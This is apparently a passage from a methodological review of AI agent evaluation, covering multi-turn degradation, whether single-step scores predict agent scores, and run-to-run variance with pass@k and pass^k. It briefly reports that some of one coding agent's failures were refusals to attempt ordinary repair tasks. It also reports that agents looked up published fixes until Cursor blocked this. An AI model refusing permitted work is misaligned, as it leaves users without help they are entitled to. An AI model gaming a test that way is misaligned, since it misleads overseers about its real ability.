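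For Llama-3.1-8B, the first stage alone raised the split score only to 55.6, so learning to wait was not enough. The models improved without a stronger teacher, which is good evidence that they already had most of the ability but failed to use it in conversation. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the test, because the training problems, though different, went through the same splitting procedure. Although the smallest model's split score improved, its concatenated score fell from 60.2 to 52.6.

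On the tool-call task, brief extra training raised Phi-4's split score from 29.9 to 89.0, well above the 67.3 it had originally scored on the concatenated version. Chen and colleagues attribute this to format, since the original model often broke the checker's strict rules and the extra training fixed that. Gaps between the two versions therefore shouldn't be read too literally, because a strict grader can lower one score more than the other even when both versions are graded the same way.

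As an alternative to training, Setti and colleagues labelled each earlier message with an estimate of its relevance and showed the model the labelled history at the final turn. This improved the average score in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks, by up to 37.7%. Part of the benefit may come from repeating the history, as in the bottom row of the GPT-4o table, rather than from the labels.

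A model might also do worse in a long conversation even when it has all the information it needs. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by taking requests that make sense alone and placing up to seven related exchanges before each one. GPT-4 wrote the assistant's earlier replies, so every model continued from the same conversation, as in a replay test. GPT-4.1 then judged each model's answer against its answer to the request alone. A model unaffected by the conversation would win half of these comparisons.

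Nine of the ten models won less than half of their comparisons. GPT-5.2 won 47.6%, GPT-5 Chat 40.2% and Olmo 3.1 32B 34.0%. These are preferences, so they don't measure how often an answer was wrong. GPT-5.2's win rate against a fixed set of reference answers fell slightly, from 83.5% without the earlier conversation to 82.1% with it. The comparison with Laban and Hayashi is loose, because the models, tasks and grading all differ, but it suggests that a conversation lowers performance far less when the model doesn't have to piece the request together from it.

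Training helped here too. Adding 10,000 artificial conversations to the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model raised its win rate against itself from 30.1% to 42.9%, but lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.7 to 61.4. Training on pairs of better and worse answers instead gave a smaller gain but left the MMLU score almost unchanged.

### Running a loop and finding the evidence

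A single-step test also supplies the relevant material, whereas an agent usually has to find it. Comparing the two scores directly therefore mixes the performance lost over repeated tool calls with the effect of having to do the research.

*Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) used a simulated hospital system with the records of 1,268 fictional patients. It tested three models on 100 of these patients under three conditions. In the first, the model received the relevant records in a prompt and answered once. In the second, it received the same records but worked as an agent, with 13 tools and up to 40 actions. In the third, the agent received only the patient's identifier and had to look everything up. The second condition separates the effect of working as an agent from the effect of having to find the records.

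The tasks were to list a patient's diagnoses, summarise the records, pick out the passages relevant to a given diagnosis, and work out what a vaguely worded order for a scan was meant to find. These scores are GPT 5.3's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | One answer, records supplied | Agent, records supplied | Agent, finds the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.705 | 0.661 | 0.841 |
| Summary | 0.342 | 0.196 | 0.142 |
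| Relevant passages | 0.826 | 0.668 | 0.674 |
| Purpose of a scan | 0.519 | 0.505 | 0.521 |

When the records were supplied, the agent loop lowered the score in 11 of the 12 model-task pairings. The exception was Llama 4 Scout on diagnosis, where the loop raised the score by 0.240. Finding the evidence made little difference to the score in most pairings outside diagnosis.

On diagnosis, all three models did best when they searched for themselves. GPT 5.3's score rose by 0.136 between the outer columns. The middle column shows that this gain came from searching, which raised the score by 0.18, while the loop lowered it by about 0.04. Mistral Large followed the same pattern.

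Surprisingly, an agent does better when it starts with less information. Park and colleagues suggest that choosing what to read works better than receiving a long history all at once, because the evidence for a diagnosis is spread over several visits. A simpler reason may be that, when they built the records, they gave each later note a list of the diagnoses from earlier visits. An agent that opens the right note can find part of the answer there, while a model with the full records has to pick it out from everything else. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

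The drop in scores under the loop is also partly due to how this particular loop was built. Sessions that ended without a readable answer scored zero, and failed sessions used 145,000 input tokens on average, against 60,000 for successful ones. A harness that trimmed its history might have prevented some of these failures. In a pilot that varied only the style of the prompt, GPT 5.3's single-answer score on summaries ranged from 0.269 to 0.411, a spread about as large as the loop's effect on the same task.

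### Leading coding agents, turn by turn

Most of these experiments used old or small models, but *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 current coding agents on 72 tasks from real software projects. A simulated developer reports a fault, often vaguely and sometimes with a wrong guess about the cause. The agent edits the code, hidden tests run, and the developer gives more information if something still fails. Each message from the developer counts as one turn, during which the agent may take many steps to read files and run programs.

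The table gives the percentage of tasks that the four leading agents had resolved after a given number of turns.

| Agent | 1 turn | 2 turns | 4 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9 | 47.2 | 66.7 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 56.9 | 76.4 | 80.6 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1 | 43.1 | 66.7 | 80.6 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5 | 38.9 | 70.8 | 81.9 |

After one turn, Claude Fable 5.1 leads the four agents with 23 tasks solved and GPT-6-Astra is last with 9. After eight turns, the gap has closed, with Astra first and Fable last. Some of Fable's failures were refusals to attempt the task. The final order means little, because 81.9% is 59 tasks and 80.6% is 58. Across all 11 agents, paired tests found a reliable difference in first-turn success for only 5 of the 55 pairs, and in eventual success for only 5.

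The one-turn column isn't a single-step score, because the agent is already working in a live code repository and the opening message usually leaves things out. In 22 of the tasks, the developer brings up a second fault only after the agent has fixed the first. Wu and colleagues also report results on 42 tasks that state everything at the start, where Fable again led, with 78.6% to Opus 5's 64.3%. Those are different tasks, so the results can't show how much any agent's score drops when the information arrives in pieces.

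The rise from one turn to eight is also hard to attribute to a single cause, because with each turn the agent gets more information, learns that its last attempt failed, and can try again. A matched control could allow the extra attempts without the extra information, for example by having the developer say only that the fault is still there.

### Simulated users

A simulated user lets evaluators repeat a conversation thousands of times, but its behavior becomes part of the test protocol. Wu and colleagues measured its influence by running four agents on the same 50 tasks with two kinds of simulated user. One always described the fault clearly and guessed the cause correctly. The other changed style from turn to turn, following patterns from 13,530 real programming sessions. Only 19% of those sessions opened with a clear description and a correct guess.

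The score is higher when an agent resolves a task sooner. Resolving it on turn $k$ of $K$ scores $(K + 1 - k)/K$, so success on the second of five turns scores 0.8. Claude Opus 5 led GPT-6-Astra by 0.688 to 0.656 with the ideal user and by 0.668 to 0.580 with the realistic one. Kimi-K3 scored higher with the realistic user than with the ideal one. The choice of user therefore affects the gaps between agents as well as the overall difficulty.

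Laban and Hayashi read 200 of their conversations and found that the simulator's mistakes had hurt the model in about 2% of them, far too few to explain the drop. They expect real conversations to go worse, since their simulated user always supplies every fact and never wanders off the subject. That isn't certain, because a real person who saw the answer "three hours" might object at once that snowballs melt, while the simulated user moved on to another piece of the task. In a preliminary test of one model, a trained Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues simulated a user who states false values and later corrects them. The model was about as accurate as with a reliable user.

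### Unequal budgets

Splitting a task across several messages can give a model more attempts at the answer, even when the total information is the same as in the one-step version. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will solve it at least once in five attempts 99% of the time. The advantage in a split conversation is much smaller because most early attempts lack necessary facts. To measure it, a tester could grade only the first answer after the last piece of information, which gives the model one attempt in each version. The tester could report that score alongside the one that counts a correct answer on any attempt.

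A tester comparing an agent with a model that answers once has to choose what to equalise, because an agent with 40 actions can read and write far more. If both get the same number of tokens, the agent uses some of them on tool calls. If neither has a token limit, the comparison shows what each method can achieve, but not what it achieves with equal tokens. Both comparisons are reasonable, and they can give different results. Even with equal token limits, a 25-point drop from 90% may not mean the same as a 25-point drop from 50%.

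### Tasks with no one-step form

The condition for equal information assumes that the user's messages exist before the conversation starts. But in a stateful task, what the agent learns depends on what it does. Suppose one agent tries to change Ms Lind's ticket before taking payment and gets an error, while another charges her card first and never sees the error. The two agents have learned different things, so no single prompt can match the information both of them had.

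The tester could put the booking, the fare rules and the timetable into one prompt and ask for a list of changes. That would measure whether the model can plan the job once the research has been done for it. It would not test whether the model can decide what to look up, react to the error or check that the payment arrived. Liang and colleagues similarly had agents describe changes instead of making them.

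Synthetic Hospital avoids most of this difficulty because its tasks only involve reading. The agent doesn't change a patient's records, so the tester can supply them in advance. When an agent has to change things, the tester can still compare two many-step versions that differ in one feature. EvoCode-Bench did this by replacing an agent's earlier work with a reference solution. Such a comparison shows how much that feature lowers the score, but not how much working in many steps lowers it overall.

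## Whether single-step scores predict agent scores

A single-step test might predict how well a system will do even at tasks that have no one-step form, and if it did so accurately, it would save a lot of money. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one SWE-bench Verified task at $1.19 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about $600 for all 500 tasks. Most of the single-step items it priced cost less than two cents each.

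Predicting a score is different from comparing it with another score. Suppose the railway tests five systems, first on questions about refund rules and then on issuing refunds.

| System | Questions answered correctly | Refunds issued correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 50% |
| B | 88% | 56% |
| C | 90% | 60% |
| D | 92% | 64% |
| E | 95% | 70% |

Each refund score is twice the question score minus 120, so scores on these questions predict refund scores perfectly. But a 5-point gain on the questions corresponds to a 10-point gain on refunds, and 70% on one test doesn't mean the same as 70% on the other.

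A forecast also doesn't explain why the two scores rise together. If system A's developer trains it on rule questions until it scores 95%, the formula will predict 70% on refunds, even if the system has become no better at issuing them.

### Evidence that total scores predict poorly

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared published single-step and agent scores for 12 models. The single-step tests included MMLU, GSM8K and EvalPlus, a set of short programming problems. The agent tests were SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and the retail and airline parts of τ²-Bench. The correlations between the two groups of scores were weak, and most were negative. Among six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88, SWE-bench Verified scores spanned 30 points.

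However, each pair matched a base model's single-step score with the finished model's agent score. Base models have learned from large amounts of text but haven't yet been trained to follow instructions and use tools. Developers differ in how much of this later training they devote to agent work, which would weaken the correlation even if a finished model's single-step score were a good predictor of its agent score.

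Qin and colleagues wanted a test that developers could use before the later training, so they turned records of successful agent and human work into almost 6,000 questions. Many of these are replay tests, in which the model sees, for example, the first part of a software repair and picks the next step from several options. Scores on these questions correlated strongly with SWE-bench Verified scores, which suggests that a question's content matters more than its single-step format. However, several models from the first analysis had no public base version, so the new correlation covers a different set of models and isn't quite comparable with the MMLU correlation. Recalculating the MMLU correlation for the new set would show how much of the improvement comes from the questions.

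In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested ten finished models on General AgentBench, which has 496 tasks in search, programming, reasoning and tool use. They also gave the models three single-step tests of reading long texts (LongBench v2, HELMET and MRCR). They describe the correlation between these tests and the agent tasks as consistently weak, except for a moderate correlation between MRCR and the reasoning tasks. That exception makes sense because the reasoning tasks are calculations from long documents and come with no tools of their own.

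Li and colleagues' method partly explains the weak result. For each pair of models, they took the absolute gap in single-step scores and the absolute gap in agent scores, then correlated the two sets of gaps. This measures whether models that are far apart on one test are also far apart on the other, but it ignores which model is ahead. For example, if three models score 10, 20 and 40 on one test and 40, 30 and 10 on another, their order is reversed, but the gaps are the same and the correlation between them is 1.

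For predicting agent scores, the relevant correlation is between the scores themselves. It is 0.46, using each model's published averages over the three long-text tests and the four agent domains. The same averages give a correlation of only 0.09 between the absolute gaps. The long-text average puts 30 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as the agent average, compared with about half by guessing. The largest error is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first on the long-text tests and sixth as an agent.

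Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026) report rank correlations in *AgentVQA* that look like similar evidence. AgentVQA has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about images and videos from agent work, such as where to tap on a phone screen or how a robot should grip an object. Its ranking of models correlated at 0.67 with MMMU-Pro (college-level questions with pictures), 0.59 with GPQA-Diamond (science questions) and 0.44 with ChartQAPro (chart reading). Gupta and colleagues conclude that strong results on general tests don't reliably predict competence as an agent.

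Those three figures can't support that conclusion, because AgentVQA is itself a single-step test. They show only that it ranks models somewhat differently from three other tests. Gupta and colleagues also used only 150 to 250 questions from each of the other tests to save money, and the extra noise probably lowered the correlations.

A separate comparison in the same paper does use an interactive test, SpatialWorld, in which agents act in simulated surroundings. Across 12 models, scores on AgentVQA's spatial-planning questions had a rank correlation of 0.895 with scores on SpatialWorld's physical tasks. AgentVQA's other subjects predicted SpatialWorld scores less well. As with Qin and colleagues' replay questions, the best predictor was the single-step test closest in content to the agent's work.

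### PACE: choosing the questions that predict best

Song and colleagues took this idea further by choosing individual questions. PACE starts with 19 single-step benchmarks, with nearly 60,000 questions in total, and picks the 100 that best predict scores on a given agent benchmark. It selects a separate set for each of four agent benchmarks: GAIA, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal (software faults reported with screenshots) and SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose a fault).

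The method has four steps.

1. For every item, calculate the rank correlation between the models' scores on the item and their scores on the agent benchmark. Ignore the sign, so that an item that good agents tend to fail counts as much as one they tend to pass.
2. Make two lists. One contains the items with the highest correlations. The other also favours items that reflect the main patterns of difference between models across the whole pool.
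3. For each list, fit a linear formula that predicts a model's agent score from its item scores.
4. Average the two predictions, with weights that depend on the agent benchmark.

With so many items and only 14 models, some items will look like good predictors by luck. Suppose 6 of 13 models pass an item at random. The chance that these are the six best agents or the six worst is 2 in 1,716. Among 10,000 such items, about 12 would appear to separate good agents from bad ones perfectly.

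Song and colleagues therefore left out one model at a time, chose the items and fitted the formula using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score. Their results with Lasso, a standard method that chooses items and weights together, show why this check is needed. On SWE-bench Verified, Lasso reproduced the scores of the models it had learned from with no error, but its predictions for left-out models had a rank correlation of 0.15 with the real scores.

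PACE did much better on left-out models.

| Agent benchmark | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

The rank correlations are better evidence that PACE works than the small errors, because the errors depend on how much the models' scores differ. When models have similar scores, guessing near the average for all of them gives a small error. PACE had its smallest error on SWE-bench Verified, where it also ranked models worst. Lasso's average error there was only 2.8 points, although its ranking was almost useless.

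A good forecast didn't require many items. Cutting the number from 100 to 25 raised the average error only from 3.8 to 4.0 points and slightly increased the rank correlation, to 0.83. With 500 items, PACE ordered 89% of pairs correctly.

The items PACE chooses can also predict an agent score without testing the same skills. SWE-bench Verified is a text-only programming benchmark, yet 63 of the 100 items that PACE chose for it are visual puzzles or questions about pictures of web pages. Song and colleagues explain that most of the 14 models already handle the ordinary programming items, so those items no longer distinguish between the models. That is plausible, but it undermines their suggestion that the chosen items show which skills each agent benchmark demands, because the items instead reflect current differences among these 14 models. A developer who trained a model on visual puzzles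 might raise its predicted programming score without improving its programming.

Leaving out one model is also a fairly easy test of whether PACE works for new ones. Eleven of the 14 models have a close relative in the set, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 or Kimi K2 and K2.5, so PACE had usually learned from a similar model. Leaving out whole families, or predicting newer models from older ones, would be a harder test and closer to how developers would use PACE. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for models with a different design or training method, and they recommend updating the set of models periodically.

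Whether PACE works for other harnesses is unknown, because all the agent scores came from one harness, OpenHands. Item scores depend on the model, not the harness, so PACE's forecast for a model would stay the same even if a better harness raised its real agent score by 15 points.

### How both findings can be true

Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance, because ten or so models are too few to measure a correlation precisely. Suppose a study of ten models finds a correlation of 0.6. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval is to convert the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$:

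$$z = \operatorname{artanh}(0.6) = 0.693, \qquad 0.693 \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{7}} = -0.048 \text{ to } 1.434.$$

Converting back gives an interval from −0.05 to 0.89. The study is therefore compatible with anything from no relationship to a very strong one. With 50 models, the interval would be 0.39 to 0.75.

The same calculation gives an interval of −0.24 to 0.84 for the correlation of 0.46 in Li and colleagues' data, and roughly 0.22 to 0.89 for PACE's correlation of 0.67 on SWE-bench Verified. A correlation of 0.46 looks like weak prediction and 0.67 like fairly good prediction, but the intervals overlap so much that the true values could easily be the same. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because related models aren't independent samples.

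Another cause is range restriction, which means that a correlation shrinks when everyone in the sample has similar ability. Let $r$ be the correlation among all models, and let $u$ be the spread of single-step scores in a narrower group, as a fraction of the spread among all models. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation in the narrower group is

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

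If $r = 0.8$ and the spread falls to a third of its original value, $r'$ is 0.41. Removing the weak models makes the prediction look much worse, even though the tests are the same.

When most models score near the top of a test, their scores are close together even if the models differ a lot. In Qin and colleagues' data, most models scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K, but from about 20 to over 60 on SWE-bench Verified. MMLU scores that fall within two points of each other are of little use for predicting agent scores.

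Whether to correct for range restriction depends on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher who wants to know whether knowledge and agent skill are related should include weak models as well as strong ones. For a company choosing between six leading models that all score about 87 on MMLU, the weak correlation within that narrow range is the relevant one.

PACE partly avoids this problem by selecting items. A total score gives equal weight to every question, including the many that all leading models answer correctly and that therefore can't distinguish between them. Selecting items that still separate the models recovers information lost in the total. Some single-step items can therefore predict SWE-bench scores even if total MMLU scores don't.

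Single-step scores would also predict agent scores if both depended on a single general ability. Scores on visual puzzles could then predict programming scores because better models tend to be better at both. PACE's results fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that newer models have had more training of every kind. Gupta and colleagues conclude instead that agent competence is a collection of separate abilities, because only some of their subjects predicted SpatialWorld scores well. But a general ability can exist alongside specific ones. A better test would check whether spatial questions still predict performance on spatial tasks among models with equal scores on everything else, which would require far more than 12 models.

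### Rankings are easier to predict than scores

A forecast can put agents in the right order and still get every score wrong. Suppose three agents really score 40, 50 and 60, and the forecast says 55, 65 and 75. The ranking is perfect, but every prediction is 15 points too high. The usual measure of how well predictions match the real scores is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E}{T}.$$

$E$ is the sum of the squared prediction errors, and $T$ is the sum of the squared differences between each real score and the average real score. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than predicting the average every time. In this example, $E$ is 675 and $T$ is 200, so $R^2 = 1 - 675/200$, or about −2.4.

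*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found this pattern in eight agent benchmarks. The study predicts an agent's full score from a subset of the same benchmark's tasks, so it isn't evidence about single-step tests. Unlike PACE, however, it also tests predictions for agents whose harness was not in the data used to fit the method.

| Agents left out of the learning data | Rank correlation | $R^2$ |
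|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Agents submitted later | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| All agents with a given harness | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth of agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the task-selection method that worked best for each benchmark. Averaged over all the methods, the rank correlations are 0.85 to 0.91 and the $R^2$ values are 0.46 to 0.74. The subset's results also count towards the full score being predicted, which raises the correlation. Even if two equal halves of a benchmark were completely unrelated, each would correlate at about 0.71 with the total. Single-step items don't have this advantage because they aren't part of the agent score. Still, the difference between the two columns is large, and a new harness is the kind of change that would shift scores more than ranks.

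Ndzomga recommends running new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. A task that every agent passes or every agent fails can't help rank them. This rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks in seven benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of about 0.94. It failed on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, where only 4 of 65 tasks fell in that range. The rule also requires full-benchmark results from at least five to ten earlier agents.

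Such a forecast is good enough for deciding which of 20 candidate models deserve a full agent test, or for checking whether a model in training is still improving relative to others. Ndzomga advises reporting rankings from the reduced test rather than scores. The railway couldn't use a ranking to decide whether an agent is ready to handle refunds, because the best of 20 agents may still get a third of them wrong. To decide that, the railway needs the agent's score on the refund task, with the harness it plans to use.

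Ndzomga also argues that rankings are generally more trustworthy than scores, since a flaw that shifts or stretches every score in the same way leaves the order unchanged. But many flaws affect some agents more than others. For example, when Cursor stopped agents from looking up published fixes, Composer 2.5 lost its lead over Opus 4.6 Max. A method fitted to the original scores would have predicted the wrong winner, even if it reproduced the leaderboard accurately.

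## Repeated runs and the size of a real difference

A ranking also depends on luck. An agent may come first in one run and third in the next, even with the same model, harness and tasks. To judge whether one agent is better than another, a tester needs to know how much each score varies between runs.

### Why two runs diverge

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, but runs still differ because the server's rounding errors depend on how it groups and orders its calculations. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny error can change which one is chosen. Hardware and time limits also add variation.

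One different token changes the probabilities of all the later ones. For an agent, it can also change the next action, and therefore what the agent observes and the state it works on. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the code and passed.

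One pair of runs can't show that the wording caused the failure, since a run that began with "Let me check" might fail too. To find out, a tester could restart the agent many times from each wording and compare the pass rates. Runs do diverge early, though. For one model at its recommended temperature, the median point of divergence was the fifth token, and at temperature 0 it was still only the 56th.

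In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business web applications, the same agent scored anywhere from 0 to 0.679 in different runs of one task, although every run began from an identical state. Scores varied most on tasks that involved several applications, where there are more decisions to get wrong.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Three measures summarise repeated attempts at a task. pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If the agent passes task $i$ with probability $p_i$ and its attempts are independent, these probabilities are $p_i$, $1-(1-p_i)^k$ and $p_i^k$, respectively. The benchmark score for each measure is its average over tasks.

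Nobody knows $p_i$, so testers estimate the measures from results. Suppose each of $N$ tasks gets $m$ attempts, with $m$ at least as large as $k$, and the agent passes task $i$ in $c_i$ attempts and fails it in $f_i$. The standard estimates for that task, which testers then average over all $N$ tasks, are

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \frac{\binom{f_i}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k \approx \frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

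$\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts from $m$. If an agent passes a task in 6 of 10 attempts, there are 120 ways to choose three of the ten. All three attempts passed in 20 of these choices, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 16.7%. All three failed in 4 of them, so pass@3 is 116/120, or 96.7%. Cubing the observed 60% pass rate would give 21.6% for pass^3. That method overestimates pass^3 on average, because a lucky set of ten attempts raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

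*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, points out that pass^k predicts the results of fresh attempts only if the attempts are independent and the setup stays the same. In a stateful test, that means restoring the starting state before every attempt.

### Two agents that both score 60%

Suppose an erratic agent has a 60% chance of success on every task, while a steady agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest. Each attempts 100 tasks eight times.

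| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass@8 | 99.9% | 60% |
| pass^8 | 1.7% | 60% |
| Standard deviation of a single-run score | 4.9 points | 0 |

The 1.7% is 0.6⁸. A static score based on one answer per question estimates pass@1, so it would be about 60% for both agents and couldn't distinguish them. The same is true of a stateful benchmark that runs each task once.

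Real agents fall between the two. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of ThinkingBox's 507 business tasks. Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.5% and a pass^20 of 47.5%. An erratic agent with the same 66.5% chance of success on every task would have a pass^20 of about 0.03%. Qwen3.8-27B was much less steady than Claude Opus 5. Its pass@1 was 51.7%, but it solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once and only 10.9% in all 20 runs.

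The choice of measure can change which agent ranks first. In *CWE-bench* (2026), agents had four attempts to repair each of 250 security flaws, and the top four scored within three points of one another on pass@1.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed in all four attempts | 138 | 132 |
| Tasks passed in some attempts | 44 | 66 |
| pass^4 | 55.2% | 52.8% |
| pass@4 | 72.8% | 79.2% |

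In *Bank-World*, a Gemini model and an Opus model each attempted 25 tasks eight times. The Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once but none in all eight attempts. The Opus model solved only 17 at least once, but it solved six of those in all eight.

pass@k is the right measure if failed attempts do no harm and something can pick out the successful one, as when a programmer runs tests on four proposed repairs and keeps one that passes. It would be a poor measure for the railway, because a failed attempt may already have cancelled Ms Lind's booking, and the next attempt would start from there. pass^k suits a job that the agent must get right for every customer. Even so, a steady agent isn't always preferable. If Ms Lind's request is among the 40% that the steady agent can't handle, asking again will never help, and the railway benefits from the steadiness only if it can recognise those requests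 and send them to a person.

The metrics pass@k and pass^k are easy to confuse. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 61% pass@1 and 25% pass@8 on τ-bench's retail tasks, but the 25% is τ-bench's pass^8. A pass@8 score can't be lower than the pass@1 score, because extra attempts can only add chances to succeed.

### How much single-run scores vary

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, or 60,000 episodes in total. The gap between a combination's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B in one harness averaged 23.9%, but its runs scored from 21.4% to 26.4%.

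The range across ten runs of the same agent is larger than the expected gap between two. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, which implies a typical gap of about 1.7 points between two runs. A gap of that size is still enough to make a reported two-point gain from single runs unconvincing.

Lowering the temperature to 0 didn't reliably make the scores steadier. In one harness, it reduced DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4%, while the standard deviation stayed at 1.0 point.

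On other benchmarks, the variation between runs differs widely. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one agent setup on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. The standard deviation was 5.4 points, slightly more than the 4.7 expected if chance alone decided each task at the same average score. Some of this variation arose because the judge model wrote new marking criteria for every run. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) found standard deviations of only 0.7 and 1.2 points for two models over three runs.

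A stable overall score can also hide tasks whose results vary from run to run. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range coding model passed 15 of 32 scenarios in all five runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100, because gains and losses on different scenarios largely cancelled out. Results were steadier in *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of particle-physics software, where 82.5% of model-task pairs had the same outcome in all five runs. *HEPToolBench 1.2* still warns against ranking models that are only one or two passes apart.

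To plan an experiment, Bjarnason and colleagues use the standard formula for the number of runs each agent needs:

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the true difference to detect. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the two $z$ values add up to 2.8. If $\sigma$ is 1.5 points, detecting a difference of two points takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a difference of one point takes 36.

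### More runs or more tasks?

This calculation applies only to the 500 tasks in the benchmark. A company that wants to know how an agent will do on its own tasks faces a second source of uncertainty, because a different selection of tasks might have been easier or harder. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat the tasks as a random sample and add the two sources together:

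$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{tasks}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{m}\right).$$

$V_{\text{tasks}}$ is the variance of the success chances $p_i$ across tasks, and $V_{\text{runs}}$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance between attempts at the same task. More attempts per task shrink only the $V_{\text{runs}}$ term, while more tasks shrink both terms.

The two agents that score 60% are the extreme cases. The erratic agent has a $V_{\text{tasks}}$ of 0 and a $V_{\text{runs}}$ of 0.24, while the steady agent has a $V_{\text{tasks}}$ of 0.24 and a $V_{\text{runs}}$ of 0. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, both scores have a standard error of 4.9 points as estimates of the agents' success rates on tasks in general. Eight attempts per task reduce the erratic agent's standard error to 1.7 points but leave the steady agent's at 4.9.

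Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the benefit of repeated runs for 16 models on a single-step test of 99 programming problems. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval around a model's score by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. Most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that averaging over repeated runs can greatly sharpen a comparison between two models. This seems to contradict Zhou's conclusion, but both can be right because Zhou's figures are for one model's score and Wang's are for the difference between two models on the same tasks. A hard task tends to lower both models' scores, so much of its effect cancels in the difference, and random variation between runs makes up a larger share of the remaining noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming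 problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points for a significant result if the analysis ignores which problems each one solved. Comparing them problem by problem, with repeated answers averaged, lowers this to between two and four points.

### Rankings on short and long tasks

Khanal and colleagues tested whether the best models on short tasks are also the best on long ones. They built 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, giving 23,392 episodes. The scores reported here are pass@1 in the simpler harness, which has no notebook.

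| Model | Shortest tasks | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 66.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 54.5% |

GLM-4.5 Air fell from first place to fourth. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same on short tasks but 20 points apart on long ones, so short-task scores would be little help in choosing between them for long jobs.

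The paper's claim that the two rankings "diverge substantially" is too strong. The same four models lead both, no model moves more than three places, and the rank correlation is about 0.8. GLM's first place on short tasks is weak evidence of a real lead, because the top four scores were within two points of one another and each had a margin of error of four or five points. Llama 3.3 70B's published scores put it seventh on the shortest tasks and sixth on the longest, so it did not rise to third or fourth place as claimed.

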